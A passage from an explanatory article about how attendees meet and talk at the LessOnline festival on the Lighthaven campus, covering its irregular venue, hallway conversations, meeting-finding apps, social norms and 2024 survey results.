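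The buildings are odd inside. Habryka told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie, in *Bits and bricks*, that about half the rooms probably exist because the inn's former owners would add a porch to a house, wall it in to make a room, and then want a new porch. As a result, every nook has a different shape and nothing lines up. McKenzie thinks this is one reason the campus works so well for conferences, since people keep running into each other between talks. He is a friend of Habryka's and was an invited writer at LessOnline, so he isn't neutral, but he has been to many other conferences.

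Conference-goers often say that the best part of an event is the "hallway track", the conversations between sessions. Habryka finds it absurd that organizers hear this year after year and still leave those conversations in the hallway. He thinks they should design the whole conference around them and keep some talks to draw people in and persuade them that the event is real.

If he is right, it is strange that so few venues look like Lighthaven. His explanation is that the employee who books a company's venue is often about five levels below the executive who decided to hold the conference. A cluster of old houses is much harder to explain to a boss than a building with one hall for 400 people and another for 200, which nobody gets fired for choosing. McKenzie adds that an unusual venue also means rethinking catering and access arrangements, which nobody wants to do when their job depends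 on the event running smoothly.

Arnold complained that hotels feel stifling and corporate. The retreat centres Lightcone had used were better, but they lacked whiteboards and, to his surprise, had few nooks.

### Whiteboards, snacks and beds

The attendee who gave the talk on cartridge games in 2024 thought the shared spaces suited conversations of four to eight people, usually near a whiteboard. In a comment on *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, a visitor who had stayed at Lighthaven for two other events praised its many natural places for groups of different sizes to gather.

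The attendee was even more impressed by how little they had to think about. Snacks were available around the clock, there were power sockets everywhere, and cupboards held all sorts of supplies. They had packed earplugs and a sleep mask, but the dorm provided both. At other conventions, they were always partly thinking about where to find food at 2am or whether their devices had enough charge. Here they could stop keeping track of such things, which left them free to think. They considered this the main benefit, rather than the time saved.

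Sleeping on the campus also gives people more chances to meet. On their first morning, the same attendee left the dorm to look for breakfast, and five people at a courtyard table invited them to join a game of Zendo, in which players try to work out a secret rule. The invitation convinced the attendee that crossing the country had been worthwhile. But Lighthaven had beds for only about 80 people when it opened for bookings, so most of the several hundred attendees must sleep elsewhere.

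The irregular layout also causes problems. After the 2024 festival, one person listed looking for rooms among the worst things about the weekend and said the bathrooms were often full. Another wanted the bathrooms marked on the map. Lighthaven has around 50 bathrooms, but nearly all belong to bedrooms, so visitors who aren't staying there probably can't use most of them. Habryka told McKenzie that at the busiest events something goes wrong with the plumbing about every 45 minutes.

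### Joining a conversation

Habryka thinks the open layout also makes it easier to join a group. At the ranch he would start walking towards people who were talking and watch how they reacted from 10 or 15 metres away. Sometimes they turned towards him or waved, and he joined them. Around 60% of the time they stayed focused on each other, and he left them alone. This took 15 or 20 seconds and interrupted nobody.

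One of the podcast's hosts objected that this takes social awareness, which rationalists are not known for. Habryka said that he had never really run into the problem, but conceded that his method relied on hints. In the opening talk, however, the summit's organizers had acted out four explicit answers to someone who asks to join a conversation. These included welcoming the person, saying that the group preferred to carry on alone, and asking the newcomer to "fishbowl", or listen without taking part, for 20 minutes. The host had seen a similar demonstration at another event, Vibecamp, and valued it because it let people say no, or leave a group, without hurting anyone's feelings.

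There is no sign that LessOnline's organizers have done the same, and some attendees could have used the help. One person found it hard to join or start conversations in 2024, especially with so many talks happening. Another had fewer good conversations than they had expected because they didn't know many people, and a third thought they would have enjoyed the weekend more with friends. The attendee from the Zendo game, by contrast, had come without their partner and suspected that this made chance meetings more likely, because they had nobody to fall back on and found couples much harder to approach than small groups.

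*LessOnline Could Use Meeting Stones* describes how its writer sometimes struggled to find people to talk to. Existing groups were tricky to join because they often had four or more people already. The writer would sit on an empty couch in one of the busiest areas and wait for company, but sometimes there were no empty couches there. They proposed that Writehaven, the festival's web app, have a button for people looking for a group. The idea came from an online game in which players without friends could click on a "meeting stone" to join a queue, and the game grouped them once there were five.

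A queue that could send five strangers to a quiet corner together seems like a good idea. Spaces that suit four to eight people are pleasant for those already in them, but someone arriving alone may find every group full. The writer's strategy may also help explain why the courtyard and Aumann Hall were packed in 2025 while other areas were nearly empty. People who want company go where they can see a crowd, and quiet corners are only useful to those who already have someone to talk to.

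### Tools for finding people

Instead of leaving conversations to chance, a conference can have attendees book meetings. EA Global, a conference series for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money), uses an app called Swapcard for this. Habryka ran the first two EA Global conferences, in 2015 and 2016, so he knew the conventional format before he had his own campus.

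| | EA Global | LessOnline |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | In London in 2025, a hotel with one huge ballroom for meals and most one-to-one meetings | A former inn with a courtyard, gardens and many small rooms |
| Programme | Organizers choose the speakers in advance | Attendees add most of the sessions |
| Meeting people | Short meetings booked through Swapcard | Chance, profiles and suggestions from a language model |

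Arnold agreed that Swapcard was very good for arranging many short meetings, but he objected to the atmosphere of "ruthless efficiency" as people went straight from one 30-minute meeting to the next with little sense of discovering anyone. He also thought the profiles felt like those at a job fair. *Opinionated Swapcard tips*, by someone who had looked through a few hundred profiles, helps explain why. Apart from a name and photo, the attendee list shows only each person's job title and company, so the writer advises people to put something meaningful in those fields even if it doesn't quite fit.

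Booked meetings don't guarantee lasting contacts either. One effective altruist scheduled about a dozen meetings at a conference in Utrecht in 2024 and didn't stay in touch with anyone they met there. At the next conference they looked for people they would have a strong reason to contact again, and thought this worked better.

For the first LessOnline, Lightcone replaced Swapcard with a shared Google document called "Names, Faces, and Conversations". People wrote about questions and ideas they were thinking about, and others could comment or add a "+1" if they wanted to talk about one. Arnold hoped that this would lead to one-to-one conversations and that popular topics would grow into impromptu group discussions in the garden. These entries are a better starting point for conversation than job titles, but a document with hundreds of them is hard to search. One attendee asked afterwards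 for a more complete and accessible version.

Lightcone built something close to that in 2025 with Writehaven, which combined the profiles with the schedule and added messages and chat. People could also ask a language model to suggest whom to meet. One attendee liked Writehaven on balance but thought the team had put it together at the last minute, since updates kept arriving all week.

That year nomagicpill ignored all this, chatted with whoever they ran into, and regretted it. Some of the conversations were horrible, but the main problem was the wasted time. Two strangers first had to find out what they could talk about, and if the other person chose an obscure subject that didn't interest nomagicpill, leaving politely took another five or ten minutes. Nomagicpill thought they could have ended these conversations more bluntly, or avoided them by reading the profiles first.

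This is a fair objection to relying on chance, but it doesn't justify a day of booked meetings, because someone can use a profile to pick out five people and then look for them in the courtyard. nomagicpill was happier with the app in 2026, when it helped people who came with a purpose find each other quickly and left others free to wander. Attendees also expected each other to move between conversations, which may have made leaving less awkward.

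### Should people skip the sessions?

In 2025, Pace told people to skip the scheduled sessions because, he said, all the interesting things happened in small conversations in the alcoves and around the firepits. This is a stronger version of Habryka's view of the hallway, and it was surprising advice because Pace had spent months asking people to run sessions.

The attendee from the Zendo game agreed that most of the value came from unplanned conversations, and had spent far more time talking in the common areas than at any other convention. But they pointed out that a talk gathers people who share a narrow interest and gives them an excuse to discuss it. Many of the chats in the alcoves also began with someone asking which sessions had been interesting. In 2026, nomagicpill usually opened with a similar question, "what's been your favorite session or conversation".

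The attendee's argument is stronger. Pace's advice works well for someone who, like him, already knows many people there, but a newcomer who skips every session loses the easiest way to meet a group with a common interest. The advice also works only if most people ignore it, because if everyone stayed by the firepits, they would have fewer new things to talk about.

Some hosts build conversation into their sessions. At the 2025 Summer Camp, one host invited people to give very short talks on their most controversial opinions. Afterwards, everyone had to find the speaker they thought was most wrong and tell them why.

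The same campus can host a much more conventional event. In *Public hands*, Cassie Thornton (2026) describes an evening there in September 2026 for people afraid that AI would kill them. The audience sat in rows of folding chairs and listened to a panel. When Thornton and a friend raised their hands after the moderator asked for sceptics, the organizers sent them to another room with one of the panelists. Thornton took this as a way of removing doubters from the discussion, though a small group may have been a better place to argue.

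Thornton had gone along for "anthropology" and was hostile throughout. She mocked the artificial grass and an espresso machine worth up to $16,000, the kind of comforts that LessOnline attendees tend to find thoughtful. Her account doesn't cover LessOnline, but it suggests that couches and a courtyard are not enough to get people talking to each other if the organizers seat people in rows.

### How people treat each other

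One attendee, who had moved from Berkeley to San Francisco, had missed being able to say whatever they were thinking. In almost all other company, they at least had to consider censoring themselves. They attributed this freedom to "high decoupling", the habit of judging an idea separately from what people associate with it. After a 2024 talk on genetic enhancement, for example, people asked what was holding the research back and how much money would fix it. The attendee from the Zendo game would have expected a political argument anywhere else.

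Habryka says the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz objected to people discussing ideas without considering what their interest signals to others. Habryka is confident that such objections were part of why Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Moskovitz funds, stopped supporting Lightcone.

People were also frank about personal matters. In a 2024 session called Hot Seat, they took turns answering questions that most people would discuss only with a therapist or a spouse. The attendee from the Zendo game didn't always enjoy it but was glad to have taken part. The same attendee also asked the staff for whatever they needed, trusting the staff to refuse if necessary, and this seemed to work fine.

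In 2025, nomagicpill noticed people trading on their name or reputation only twice. Badges showed only a name, so nomagicpill sometimes talked to someone for half an hour before learning that the person had a prestigious job. They liked this because it made them less afraid of asking a foolish question. Fans gathered around the famous writers, but the writers never encouraged it. In 2026, nomagicpill thought that the writers' busyness and other people's misplaced fear were almost the only barriers to talking to the writers.

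The plain badges caused one problem. In both 2024 and 2025, the attendee from the Zendo game got a badge with only their legal name, which nobody there would recognize, even though the festival is for meeting people known only by their usernames.

People also trusted each other enough to leave their belongings lying around, even laptops. The same attendee guessed that anyone who could afford a ticket was unlikely to bother with petty theft, but still found the trust remarkable. They were equally struck by how people handled illness in 2025. Someone who tested positive for Covid left and told everyone in the chat, so that people they had met would know. When the attendee fell ill, they stayed outdoors where possible, wore a mask indoors and warned people before talking to them for long. The mask made socializing harder, because the attendee could no longer smile at people they recognized.

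Although the conversation was varied, the attendee estimated that 80% to 90% of the people there in 2024 were men, and felt reluctant to flirt with anyone because of this. The attendee saw noticeably more women the next year, but others thought this was mostly because more people had brought their partners.

The attendee who had moved to San Francisco found it harder to think clearly when surrounded by clutter, and preferred the neat chairs and cleaner common areas of EA Global. Someone else replied that the venue was not messy compared with similar events.

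### The 2024 survey

In Lightcone's survey, attendees rated the first festival 8.7 out of 10 on average. When asked whether they would come again, 75% said yes, 23% said maybe and 2% said no. Lightcone didn't publish the number of responses. People who had a bad time may have been less likely to answer, so the true average could be lower.

Ticket sales are harder to fake. When Lightcone emailed the first year's attendees to announce the 2025 dates, 50 of them bought tickets before the new website was up. That is about one in eight, and many of the others were invited writers who might not have needed a ticket.

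Attendees made similar comments elsewhere, most often praising the chance conversations, the comfortable venue and getting to know other writers. One autistic attendee, who had expected to suffer, wrote that the best thing about the weekend was that it didn't hurt. Another said it was the only conference where they had talked to strangers and come away with a possible lasting connection. The most common complaints were that the event was crowded and that it was hard to find people for one-to-one conversations. Lightcone expected to improve both in 2025. Writehaven probably made it easier to find people, but the attendee from the Zendo game found the campus noticeably more crowded than before.
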